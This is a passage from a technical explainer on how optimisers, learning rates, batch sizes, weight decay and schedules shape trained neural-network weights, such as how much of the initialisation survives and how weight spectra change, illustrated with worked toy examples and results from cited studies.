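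The main experiment covered five optimisers and five batch sizes, with ten random seeds for each combination and 6,250 networks in all. Every run lasted 300 epochs and used a cosine schedule starting at η = 0.001, a deliberately low learning rate for SGD. The researchers kept the version from each run with the lowest loss on validation images.

At batch size 128, SGD without momentum fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training images at every starting scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 at the largest, a spread of about 26.5 points. The spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Momentum cut SGD's spread from 22.8 to 10.9 points at batch size 16 but hardly reduced it at 128.

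The other optimisers must have done better because of their updates, since weight decay was too weak to explain the difference. Adam had none, and AdamW and Muon used λ = 0.0001, which at batch size 128 shrinks the starting weights by less than 1 per cent over the whole run.

The normalisation in these networks is probably part of the explanation. Most layers of ResNet-9 are scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying their weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Weights 25 times larger then have gradients 25 times smaller, so an SGD step is 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradient, so they become only 25 times smaller relative to the weights. If this is right, SGD retains the starting weights partly because its step size was too small from the start.

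#### Training for longer

To test whether SGD needed more time, Das and colleagues trained networks with it for 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, with one seed per setting. The spread was still about 26 points at batch size 128 and 21.9 at batch size 16.

This control is not decisive, because the researchers again kept the version with the lowest validation loss. In the 300-epoch runs at batch size 128, that version occurred at epoch 15 on average for the smallest scale and epoch 60 for the largest. If the long runs reached their lowest loss about as early, the extra 4,700 epochs had little chance to affect the result. The final epoch of the 300-epoch runs offers better evidence because it involves no selection. At that point, validation accuracy was still 85.6 per cent from the smallest scale and 61.2 per cent from the largest.

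#### A larger learning rate and an L2 penalty

Changing the optimiser settings reduced the spread much more than training for longer did. At batch size 16, the spread fell from 22.8 points with an SGD learning rate of 0.001 to 9.7 with 0.01 and 4.5 with 0.1. At batch size 128, it fell from 26.5 points with a rate of 0.001 to 23.8 with 0.01 and 8.1 with 0.1. These runs used no weight decay, so the reduction came from the gradient updates alone.

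Adding an L2 penalty removed nearly all of the remaining dependence. In plain SGD the penalty is equivalent to weight decay, so the survival factor applies. The table gives the results at batch size 128. The third column is calculated without the cosine schedule, as in Das and colleagues' estimates, and the fourth is calculated with it.

| Starting η | λ | λ·Ση at constant η | Start left by decay | Spread (points) |
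|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 95% | 23.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 79% | 21.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 62% | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 62% | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.9% | 0.3 |

The two rows at 0.94 are the most informative because one has ten times the learning rate of the other and a tenth of the penalty, yet their spreads differ by only about a point. We would expect this if the product λ·Ση matters more than either setting alone. However, most rows come from a single seed, so small differences between them mean little.

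Das and colleagues also tested a well-tuned SGD recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, randomly altered training images and 200 epochs. At batch size 128 the spread was 0.0 points and test accuracy was 94.2 per cent, the highest in the study. They compared only the two extreme starting scales here, so they would have missed a difference at intermediate scales. The recipe also changes several things at once, so the result can't be credited to any one of them.

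All of these experiments measure how far accuracy depends on the starting scale, not whether the random starting pattern is still visible in the weights. A network could reach the same accuracy from every scale and still contain most of W₀, for instance in directions that its inputs never use. Das and colleagues did compare the overall size of the weights, and found that larger starting weights led to larger final ones under SGD with a low learning rate, while Adam, AdamW and Muon brought weights that started at different sizes towards a common size. But two matrices of the same overall size can contain very different amounts of their starting values.

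### Three clocks

Epochs are a poor measure of how quickly the start loses its influence. Das and colleagues propose three cumulative sums instead, which they call clocks:

- (1/B)·Ση² for SGD with batch size B
- λ·Ση for weight decay or an L2 penalty
- Ση for adaptive optimisers such as Adam

The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and has to learn the product ab = 2. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to ab, the gradient is gb for a and ga for b. A gradient descent step with a very small learning rate η changes a² and b² by the same amount, −2ηgab, so a² − b² stays constant. Starting from (1, 1), the weights end at about (1.41, 1.41). Starting from (3, 1), they end at about (2.91, 0.69). Both networks compute the same function, but their weights depend on where they started.

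A step of ordinary size changes this slightly. Expanding the squares shows that one SGD step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²g². At the solution g averages zero, but with noisy data its variance across batches is proportional to 1/B, so the average shrinkage per step is proportional to η²/B. This gives the first clock. Weight decay multiplies a² − b² by (1 − ηλ)² at each step, which gives the second.

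The first clock can explain why longer training failed. At batch size 128 and η = 0.001, it reaches only 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. At batch size 16 and η = 0.01, it reaches 4.7 after 300 epochs, and the spread fell to 9.7 points. At batch size 128 and η = 0.1, it reaches 7.3, and the spread was a similar 8.1 points. Even at a clock value of about 470, with batch size 16 and η = 0.1, the spread was still 4.5 points, though those networks fitted only 91 per cent of their training images.

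The argument for the third clock is that Adam divides the gradients of a and b by different amounts, so the two changes no longer cancel and a² − b² changes in proportion to η instead of η². This shows how fast Adam can move away from the constraint, but not that training with Adam removes the influence of the starting weights. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, as Adam roughly does in its first steps, moves a and b by equal amounts when both are positive, so a − b keeps its starting value. The toy example alone therefore doesn't explain why Adam depends so little on the starting scale in ResNet-9.

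At each epoch, Das and colleagues estimated how steeply validation accuracy changed with σ_w. This slope stayed nearly constant over the epochs for SGD with a low learning rate, but fell by a factor of 10 to 100 for Adam, AdamW and Muon. When they plotted the slope against the matching clock, the curves for the five batch sizes roughly coincided, both for SGD and for Adam. They present the clocks as a way to organise the results, not as a theorem about such networks, and they tested them only on image classifiers with batch normalisation.

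### Erasing a picture from the weights

A more direct test is to put something recognisable into the starting weights and see whether it is still there after training. Bernstein and Newhouse (2025), in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, did this with the hidden layer of a simple network 1,024 neurons wide. They set some entries of the starting weight matrix to zero, in the shape of the letter "a". They then trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps at ten learning rates, once with ordinary gradient descent and once with what they call dualised gradient descent. For a square matrix, the dualised update equalises the strengths of the gradient's patterns, as Muon does.

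At the highest stable learning rate, dualised training erased the letter drawn in the starting weights and reached higher training accuracy than the ordinary method. Bernstein and Newhouse show the erasure with images of the trained matrices, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement, but it contradicts the common belief that the weights of very wide networks necessarily stay close to their starting values.

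They attribute this to the stable rank of the updates. An n×n update with a largest singular value of 1 and stable rank r has entries of typical size √r/n. For n = 1,024, that is about 0.001 if the update has a single pattern and 0.031 if all its patterns are equally strong. A random orthogonal starting matrix, whose singular values are all 1, also has entries of about 0.031. A single-pattern update with a largest singular value of 1 therefore changes a typical entry by about 3 per cent, and the letter stays readable. A dualised update with the same largest singular value has entries as large as those of the starting matrix.

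Bernstein and Newhouse add that the batch must not be too small. In a simple network like this one, each example contributes one pattern to the gradient, so a batch of 16 gives at most 16 patterns, and equalising their strengths can't create more.

Weight decay alone would not have erased the letter, because it shrinks every entry by the same factor. The zeros stand out from their neighbours as clearly as before until the updates are large enough to mask the difference.

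### Checking a trained network

With a saved copy of the starting weights, it takes two numbers per layer to find out how much of them is left. Multiply the final and initial matrices entry by entry, add up the products and call the result P. Write ‖W‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Then

c = P / ‖W₀‖² and r = P / (‖W_T‖·‖W₀‖)

The coefficient c estimates the fraction of W₀ that remains, and exp(−λ·Ση) is the fraction that would remain under weight decay alone. If the two agree, decay accounts for the reduction. If c is clearly lower, the updates have also cancelled part of W₀.

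The correlation r between the starting and final weights measures how much initialisation contributes to the look of the matrix, because r² is the share of the final squared weight that lies along the starting weights. In a diffuse layer with r = 0.9, 81 per cent of the squared weight comes from initialisation. If r is near zero, the updates produced the diffuse look, and decaying the starting weights further won't remove it. For two unrelated random 1,024×1,024 matrices, r is typically within about 0.001 of zero, so a value of 0.02 is easy to detect even though it accounts for only 0.04 per cent of the squared weight.

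How much of the starting weights survives can differ widely between layers of the same network, as it did in Lee's, so each layer has to be checked separately. Many training scripts apply weight decay to only some weights, or use Muon for the hidden layers and AdamW for the rest.

Subtracting c·W₀ before computing a spectrum also works better than following the advice to subtract the whole starting matrix W₀. If only 5 per cent of W₀ is left after training, subtracting all of it leaves −0.95 W₀ in the result, which is almost as much noise as the network started with.

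If nobody saved the starting weights, running the original initialisation code with the same seed and software versions may recreate them. A correlation near zero in every layer could then mean either that little of the starting weights survived training or that the recreated weights are wrong. Comparing the recreated weights with any checkpoint from early in the run distinguishes the two, since the checkpoint's weights should still correlate strongly with the true starting weights.

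## Choosing the learning rate and batch size

When the learning rate is very small, it affects how fast plain gradient descent moves but not the path it takes. As the learning rate approaches zero, the weights follow a fixed curve called gradient flow, and the sum of the learning rates over all steps, Ση, measures how far along the curve they are. For example, a weight with curvature 1 that starts at distance 1 from its best value is at distance 0.366 after 100 steps at η = 0.01 and 0.368 after 1,000 steps at η = 0.001, with Ση = 1 in both cases. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) points out that SGD with small batches has the same limit.

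Without weight decay, any effect of the learning rate η on the final weights must come from steps too large to follow the gradient-flow path, from gradient noise, or from stopping early. The effect of stopping early is easy to mistake for the other two. Suppose a network has to learn one pattern with curvature 10 and another with curvature 0.1. By the time the summed learning rate Ση reaches 1, it has learned nearly all of the first and 10 per cent of the second. With a tenth of the learning rate and the same number of steps, it has learned 63 per cent and 1 per cent. The weight matrices differ only because the two runs stopped at different points on the same path.

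### The stability limit

Each step multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. If this factor is negative, the weight overshoots. At curvature 50, a learning rate of 0.03 gives a factor of −0.5, so the weight lands on the other side at half the distance and soon settles. A rate of 0.05 gives −1.5, so every step lands further away than the last. The steps diverge when η exceeds 2/h, which is 0.04 here.

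The curvature of the loss varies across directions in weight space, and the largest curvature limits how high the learning rate can be. Training at a fixed rate η can settle only where the largest curvature is below 2/η. This bound is 2,000 at η = 0.001 and 20 at η = 0.1, so a larger rate rules out more of the solutions that fit the data.

A learning rate above the limit always makes training diverge if the loss is exactly quadratic, but on real losses training can also continue without either diverging or settling. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) analyse a model with one weight θ that predicts xθ², where the correct θ is 1. If x is always 1, the loss is ¼(1 − θ²)², the curvature at the solution is 2 and the limit is η = 1. At η = 0.9 the weight settles at 1. At η = 1.1 it ends up jumping between 0.81 and 1.12, and the loss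 alternates between 0.028 and 0.015 for as long as training continues. They proved that, for a certain range of learning rates, the weight also keeps jumping from side to side when x varies at random. They call this plateau loss stabilisation.

### The edge of stability

In full-batch gradient descent on neural networks, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise during training until it is close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It then stays near that value, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls in the long run. Cohen and colleagues described this in 2021 and called it the edge of stability.

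In the two-weight network from the previous section, trained to satisfy ab = 2, the learning rate can change which solution gradient descent reaches. The largest curvature at a solution is a² + b². From the start (3, 1), very small steps lead to about (2.91, 0.69), where the curvature is 8.9. At η = 0.3, gradient descent can't settle there because the curvature exceeds the limit of 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7. It overshoots several times, producing large gradients that shrink a² − b², a quantity that very small steps leave constant. The weights end at about (1.68, 1.19), where the curvature is 4.2.

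This example has no noise, so finite steps alone changed the weights. Both solutions compute the same function, but the two layers' weights are closer in magnitude in the second. In a larger network, the spectrum of a single layer could also depend on the learning rate η even if the function does not.

Low curvature is not a reliable sign that a network will do well on new data. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite evidence that full-batch gradient descent with large steps can reach low-curvature solutions that generalise poorly.

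### How noise produces sparse features

Many training recipes for image classifiers begin with a large constant learning rate and lower it later. Andriushchenko and colleagues reproduced this schedule with ResNet-18, a standard classifier, on CIFAR-10. Test error ranged from 12 to 35 per cent depending on the rate and how long they kept it high. The training loss hardly changed during the high-rate phase, but a longer phase gave a better network, so the weights were improving in a way that the training loss didn't measure.

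SGD with one example per step is exactly equivalent to full-batch gradient descent with random noise added to the labels, where the variance of the noise is proportional to the training loss. The noise normally fades as the network fits its data, but a large learning rate keeps the loss on a plateau, so the noise persists.

The effect of this noise is clearest in a diagonal linear network, which predicts the sum of uᵢvᵢxᵢ over its inputs xᵢ. The gradient for uᵢ has vᵢ as a factor, and the gradient for vᵢ has uᵢ, so the noise in a pair of weights is proportional to their size. Such noise tends to shrink the weights. If a number starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, its average stays at 1, but after ten steps of each kind the number is 0.056. Pairs that aren't needed to fit the data shrink towards zero in this way, while the gradient maintains the others.

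One experiment used 80 examples with 200 inputs each, only 20 of which mattered. One run used a small step size throughout, and three others used a large step size for the first 10, 30 or 50 per cent of training. The network's weights, u and v, became sparser during the large-step phase, as the number of nonzero products uᵢvᵢ fell. Longer large-step phases led to lower test loss.

Andriushchenko and colleagues only conjecture that the same mechanism applies to deep networks, where they used a different measure. They trained DenseNets, another family of image classifiers, without weight decay and measured the average share of neurons in a layer that were active and distinct, counting neurons whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. Near the end of the network, the share was typically 50 to 60 per cent with small steps and 10 to 20 per cent with larger ones. Larger steps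 also reduced test error on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, from 60 to 35 per cent. They leave open whether the sparser features caused the improvement.

These are activations, the outputs of a layer, and they can be sparse even when the weights are not. In a smaller network with 100 neurons and one input, the simplification came from neurons that output zero on much of the data, not from weights that were zero. Someone looking only at the weight matrix could easily miss this simplification.

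With small steps, the early and middle layers of the deep image classifiers stayed very close to their random initialisation, so the weights in those layers would look diffuse.

### Large steps without noise

Large learning rates can worsen predictions when training lacks the noise of SGD. Even and colleagues trained diagonal networks to recover a vector with 3 nonzero entries out of 30, from 20 examples. Raising the learning rate improved predictions with SGD but worsened them with full-batch gradient descent. Both effects were strongest just below the rate at which training diverges.

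They also derived a formula that helps to explain the difference. Infinitely many vectors β fit the 20 examples exactly. If the weights start small, with scale αᵢ for entry i, gradient flow ends near the vector that minimises

Σ ln(1/αᵢ)·|βᵢ|

When all the αᵢ are equal, this penalty favours sparse vectors. Finite steps change the factor ln(1/αᵢ) to roughly

ln(1/αᵢ) + ½ Σ (ηgᵢ)²

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to βᵢ and the sum runs over the training steps. If the added term is similar for all entries, the result is the same as starting from smaller weights, which favours sparsity. If it is much larger for the entries that the solution needs, those entries carry the heaviest penalty, and training may put weight on the wrong ones.

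Suppose the three true entries are 1 and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. At the first step, the expected squared gradient from a single example is 5 at the true entries and 3 elsewhere. The gradient averaged over all 20 examples has an expected square of 1.2 at the true entries and 0.15 elsewhere. The ratio is therefore 1.7 for SGD and 8 for full-batch descent, so the noise in SGD spreads the penalty more evenly across the entries.

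When full-batch steps are small enough to follow gradient flow, the learning rate should hardly matter. This agrees with a matrix-completion experiment in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (Hou, Sra and Yurtsever, 2025). They reconstructed a 100×100 matrix of rank 3 from 900 of its entries, using gradient descent on a product of two full-size factors. After a million steps, the spectrum of the solution had no clear relation to the learning rate, but smaller starting weights gave a spectrum that fell off faster.

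### The useful range of initial rates

For SGD, a larger learning rate helps only up to a point. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at many constant rates, then either fine-tuned each one at a small rate or averaged the weights of several consecutive checkpoints. They made every trained layer scale-invariant and held the overall size of the weights constant. Otherwise the weights would have grown or shrunk during training, changing the effective learning rate even at constant η.

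The important boundary is the convergence threshold, the highest constant learning rate at which the training loss still approaches its minimum. The researchers divide learning rates into three regimes and split the second in two.

| Initial rate | Training at this rate | After fine-tuning at a small rate | Input features the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime 1, below the threshold | Converges | No better than a well-chosen constant rate | Many, to a similar degree |
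| Regime 2A, just above it | Loss levels off | Best accuracy, whichever small rate follows | Few, and the most useful ones |
| Regime 2B, further above it | Loss levels off higher | Worse, and dependent on the small rate | Progressively less useful information |
| Regime 3, the highest rates | Accuracy at chance | Sometimes better than from a fresh start | No meaningful ones |

The useful range of learning rates, 2A, is narrow. At lower rates, networks reach solutions that a later increase in the rate can push them out of. At higher rates, they fail to find a region of good solutions, although gradually lowering the rate can fix this.

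The last column comes mainly from an artificial task with 16 features, any one of which is enough to classify an example. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the trained networks on examples that contained only one of the features. At low learning rates, accuracy was similar for all 16, and the networks did not rely firmly on any of them. In regime 2A, accuracy was much higher for some features than for others, and this preference remained after fine-tuning. In regime 2B, accuracy declined even on ordinary examples.

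The experiments on photographs used bands of spatial frequency in place of features: the constant background colour, coarse shapes, medium detail and fine detail. Networks trained in regime 2A relied mainly on medium detail, which earlier research had linked to good performance on new images. So these networks don't appear to select features arbitrarily or simply to favour the coarsest ones.

This qualifies the DenseNet result, because sparsity peaks in regime 2A and does not keep increasing with the learning rate. However, the two studies measured different properties, neither of which can be determined from a spectrum. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted active neurons, whereas Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested which parts of the input a network depends on.

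Sadrtdinov and colleagues compared the weights of networks fine-tuned from the same starting point at different small learning rates by measuring the angle between them. In regime 2A the resulting weights were very close, and test error stayed low along the straight line between them. In regime 2B they were farther apart, and in regime 3 the angle approached 90 degrees, as for two unrelated random vectors. The final weights of a network from regime 2A therefore depend much less on how one finishes the training. This is useful to anyone who wants to inspect the weights, though it doesn't make them simpler.

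The main pattern also held for a ResNet-18 trained conventionally, with momentum, weight decay and altered images, although regime 3 did not appear. The network reached about 95 per cent accuracy with the best initial learning rates. All the experiments used images or artificial data, so the boundaries between regimes may be different, or matter less, for language models.

One can find the threshold by training for a few epochs at several learning rates and checking whether the training loss falls to a low value or gets stuck. A binary search then narrows it down quickly. The threshold is a range rather than a single value, because it shifts somewhat with the length of training and because the network may never completely fit heavily altered training images, even at low rates.

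### Effects on the spectrum of the weights

The evidence on weight spectra is more limited. In additional experiments on a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, *From SGD to Spectra* reports that the gap between the largest and the median singular value widened in every layer examined as the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The fitted slope was highest in the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, at about 0.81, and was about 0.16 in the output layer. Past a critical learning rate, the gap narrowed again.

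The paper attributes the widening to stronger noise. However, doubling every weight would also double this gap, so some of the increase could come from weights that moved further in the same time. Measuring the stable rank instead would have avoided this problem.

Networks with the same test loss can also have different spectra. Hou and colleagues trained small networks in which a diagonal layer sits between two layers of limited size. With Adam at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, the test losses were nearly equal, but the singular values fell off less steeply at the lower rate. The networks also lost different amounts of accuracy when weak patterns were removed. The researchers do not name the dataset in this comparison. Nearly equal losses match their results for predicting taxi journey times, where the test loss was 0.000005248 at both rates, but not their results for predicting house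 prices, where it was 0.0013 at the higher rate and 0.0023 at the lower.

Test loss therefore can't be used to infer the spectrum, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of step size. Both runs lasted the same number of epochs, so the summed learning rate, Ση, was a tenth as large at the lower rate. Some patterns that matter little for the loss may not have finished growing or shrinking. The taxi network's layer is also very small, with only ten patterns.

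*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) derives a theoretical bound on how much the distribution of singular values can still change when a language model is pretrained without weight decay. It assumes that the weights keep growing, as they usually do when nothing shrinks them. The bound is proportional to η/‖W‖, the learning rate divided by the size of the matrix, so at a constant learning rate it falls as the weights grow. A spectrum could therefore stop changing while the model is still learning, because each update has become small relative to the matrix. The result applies to a simplified model, and it doesn't predict which spectrum the matrix will settle on or whether a higher learning rate would make that spectrum more concentrated. Weight decay stops the growth and changes the result, as a later section explains.

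#### Heavy tails from large steps

*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* shows that gradient noise can make the weights themselves heavy-tailed. This is different from a heavy-tailed spectrum, which can arise because some entries of the weight matrix are extremely large or because entries of ordinary size are strongly correlated. The paper covers the first possibility and leaves a proof for spectra to future work.

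The spectrum can develop a heavy tail even without gradient noise. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) describes experiments that Kothapalli and colleagues published in 2024 and 2025. They trained networks to imitate another network and eliminated gradient noise by using all the examples in every step. Large steps with gradient descent or Adam could first produce a single outlier in the spectrum and later a heavy tail.

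The threshold for visible patterns explains the outlier. It was 0.64 in the earlier example of a random 1024×1024 matrix. Suppose the first gradient consists mainly of one pattern of strength 2, unrelated to the random weights. A step with η = 0.1 adds a pattern of strength 0.2, which is below the threshold and therefore not visible. A step with η = 1 adds one of strength 2.0, which appears as a singular value of about 2.20. Ten steps with η = 0.1 would produce the same outlier if the gradient stayed constant, so one should compare runs at equal Ση before attributing the outlier to step size.

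The later heavy tail requires more than this one pattern, and the number of steps it takes to develop can vary widely. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times* reports that one run may first meet a criterion for heavy tails at step 5 and another at step 190, and both may end with similar exponents. Measuring the spectrum only at the end would miss this difference in timing.

These experiments used controlled models in which the correct function is known. They show that a heavy tail is not proof of gradient noise, but they do not measure how much of the tail in an ordinary trained network comes from large steps and how much from noise.

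### Batch size

Batch size affects the weights mainly through noise, so one can often treat it together with the learning rate. Each SGD step adds noise with variance proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Reaching a given sum of learning rates over training, Ση, takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the accumulated variance is proportional to η/B. Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise replace η with η/B when they extend their analysis from single examples to larger batches.

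By this rule, η = 0.1 with batches of 128 and η = 0.2 with batches of 256 should give similar weights after the same number of epochs. Doubling the batch size without changing η halves both η/B and Ση over those epochs, so any difference in the weights could come from weaker noise or from less training. The first clock of Das and colleagues, (1/B)·Ση², combines both quantities. At a constant learning rate, it equals η/B times Ση.

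The rule of scaling the learning rate η in proportion to the batch size B fails once η gets near the stability limit. At curvature 50, the limit is η = 0.04. One can go from η = 0.01 and B = 32 to η = 0.02 and B = 64, but doubling both again puts η at the limit. For batches larger than that, no learning rate makes training behave as it does with a small batch.

AdamW needs a different ratio of learning rate η to batch size B than SGD does, because it divides each gradient by its typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, that size is proportional to 1/√B, so the effective step size at a fixed η grows in proportion to √B. The relevant ratio is then η/√B instead of SGD's η/B. Quadrupling the batch size therefore requires doubling the learning rate, whereas SGD's rule would quadruple it. In practice, the best learning rate can fall between the two.

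#### Batch size in language models

*Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026), the most extensive recent test on language models, trained many variants of a GPT-style model with 12, 36 or 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters. Most of the 12-layer variants used batches of 1 to 32 sequences, each 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The paper compared 12-layer models when each first reached a loss of 3.2 on held-out text.

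At equal loss, models trained with different batch sizes had clearly different activation spectra. To compute these, Liu and colleagues collected the vectors that a layer produced for held-out text and measured how their variance was spread across directions. Control runs that differed only in their random seed had much more similar spectra than runs with different batch sizes. Batch size affected the spectra with both Adam and Muon, but more strongly with Muon, where the leading directions also held more of the variance.

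The spectrum early in training also predicted how efficiently a model would learn. Liu and colleagues fitted a slope to the weaker directions, for instance those ranked 100 to 200 in the 12-layer models. Within a model variant, batch sizes that gave a flatter slope, meaning a more even spectrum, reached the target loss with fewer tokens, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. The prediction worked best for the deepest layer they measured and was weak or inconsistent for early and middle layers. This result is a reason not to treat a concentrated spectrum as good in itself.

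Liu and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, trying values around both the linear and the square-root rule. This makes the comparison fair, but both η and η/B changed with B, so the experiment doesn't test whether equal ratios give equal structure. It does show that batch size affects the activations even when each batch size has a suitable learning rate.

Batch size may not affect weight matrices in the same way as activations, because activations also depend on the input to a layer. For example, an identity matrix has a perfectly even spectrum, but if its inputs vary mostly along three directions, so do its outputs. Smaller batches tend to give weight matrices heavier tails, which suggests some effect, but this evidence comes mostly from smaller networks and rarely from comparisons at the same loss. Computing the stable rank and the outliers of the weight matrices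 in models like those of Liu and colleagues, at the same loss, would provide the missing comparison.

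## Choosing a schedule for coarse and fine patterns

A schedule sets the step size at each point in training, so its effect depends on what the network still has to learn then. Networks usually learn strong patterns before weak ones. The clearest explanation comes from Saxe and colleagues' 2013 analysis of a two-layer linear network (one without nonlinear functions).

### Why strong patterns come first

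Suppose the data link several input directions to several output directions, each pair with its own strength s. If the starting weights are small and line up with these pairs, the network learns each pair independently. Call the first layer's strength for one pair a and the second layer's b. The network as a whole then has strength u = ab, and the loss is ½(s − u)². Under very small gradient steps, a changes at the rate b(s − u) and b at the rate a(s − u). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and

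du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where the time t is the summed learning rate, Ση. Growth is slow at first because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, which is still tiny. It is faster for larger s. Starting from u₀, a pattern reaches 90 per cent of its final strength at

t = ln(9(s/u₀ − 1)) / 2s

With u₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 takes 1.02 time units to reach 90 per cent of its final strength, and a pattern of strength 1 takes 3.40. When the stronger pattern reaches 90 per cent, the weaker one is only at 7 per cent. The stable rank of each layer is 1.02 at that moment and 1.25 at the end of training, so an early checkpoint seems to contain one pattern although the data contain two.

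The learning rate doesn't affect this order as long as the steps stay small. A smaller starting value widens the gap, so with u₀ = 0.0001 the times are 1.60 and 5.70.

A pattern is "strong" here if its input and output directions vary closely together in the data, whether or not the pattern is meaningful to a person. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports similar behaviour in real networks, where the largest singular values of the middle matrices grew disproportionately fast. This fits the linear theory but doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same.

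### The trade-off between high and low rates

A weak pattern needs a large Ση, which a high learning rate supplies in fewer steps. Other parts of the solution need precise weights, which a high rate can't reach because gradient noise keeps moving the weights away from their best values. A low rate fits these parts easily, but a network trained at a low rate from the start may fit precise but unhelpful detail first, leaving little training signal for learning anything else.

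Li, Wei and Ma (2020), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, constructed data in which this happens. Their examples contain two kinds of feature, broad and fine. A straight boundary separates the classes on the broad feature, but the feature is so noisy that a network needs many examples to find the boundary. The fine feature takes one of three nearly identical directions. The middle one belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. With 10,000 input dimensions, the middle direction has length 1 and the outer two lie only 0.001 away from it. A network can memorise the fine feature from a few examples, but it needs precise weights to do so.

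In the informal version of their theorem, 20 per cent of the examples contain only the broad feature, 20 per cent only the fine one and 60 per cent both. At a high learning rate, the network can't fit the fine feature, so it learns the broad one from all the examples that contain it, 80 per cent of the data. It adds the fine feature once the rate falls. At a low rate, the network fits the fine feature first and can then classify the examples with both features correctly, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Under the logistic loss used in the proof, an example's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 at the class boundary to 0.007 at a margin of 5. The network has to learn the broad feature from the 20 per cent of examples that contain only that feature, and it does worse on new examples that require it.

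The proof covers a two-layer network with a fixed second layer and artificial noise in the updates. Li and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images by adding a small patch that a network could memorise. Networks with a low initial rate memorised the patch immediately, and their accuracy on unmodified images suffered, while those with a high initial rate did not learn the patch until the rate was reduced. In ordinary CIFAR-10 training, an initial rate of 0.01 gave higher accuracy than 0.1 until the first reduction at epoch 60 and lower accuracy afterwards, so early accuracy is a poor guide to the best initial rate.

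Noise seems to matter more here than the learning rate itself. Li and colleagues obtained the same theoretical guarantee with a low learning rate by adding noise inside the network and reducing it later, and this also worked in their experiments.

You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?*, reached a related conclusion using a dataset with ten classes. Half of its examples contained simple patterns (10 variants per class) and half contained complex ones (100 per class). The researchers fed the two kinds into the network through different channels so they could measure accuracy on each separately. They concluded that a high initial learning rate keeps the network from memorising noise, and that lowering the rate helps it learn the complex patterns. They also found that what networks learned in later stages transferred less well to other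 datasets.

When You and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with small batches, lowering the learning rate clearly improved accuracy. When they used the full dataset in every step, it made almost no difference, regardless of when they lowered it. They argued that full-batch training can't oscillate for long, because it either settles or diverges depending on the rate. The edge of stability, described two years later, contradicts that argument, but the experiment still suggests that lowering the rate helps mainly by reducing the effect of gradient noise.

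A high learning rate does not necessarily favour the easiest features. The best initial rates found by Sadrtdinov and colleagues favoured useful medium-scale detail in photographs over background colour and coarse shapes.

### Warmup, cosine decay and warmup-stable-decay

Most current schedules begin with warmup, which raises the learning rate from near zero to its peak, usually in a straight line. AdamW's first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient, so without warmup training would begin with full-size steps based on very few batches. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, cite evidence that warmup also allows a higher peak rate and improves the final result.

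Cosine decay starts lowering the learning rate as soon as warmup ends. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) holds the rate at its peak for most of training, then lowers it to zero in a short final phase called the cooldown. The table applies the formulas from *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) to a run of 10,000 steps with 500 warmup steps and 2,000 cooldown steps.

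| Step | Cosine (share of peak rate) | WSD (share of peak rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% |
| 5,250 | 50% | 100% |
| 8,000 | 11% | 100% |
| 9,000 | 3% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The summed rate Ση is 5,000 times the peak for cosine and 8,750 times the peak for WSD. With a peak of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, weight decay alone would shrink the starting weights to 61 per cent of their original size under cosine and 42 per cent under WSD. Two runs with the same peak and λ can therefore end with different weights for reasons unrelated to when the cooldown began.

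Cosine decay requires choosing the training length in advance. Dremov and colleagues point out that continuing after the learning rate reaches its minimum gives worse results than a single cosine schedule of the right length. With WSD, one can save a checkpoint during the stable phase, run a cooldown from it, and later resume from the same checkpoint at the high rate. This is also convenient for studying weights, because several cooldowns can start from the same matrices.

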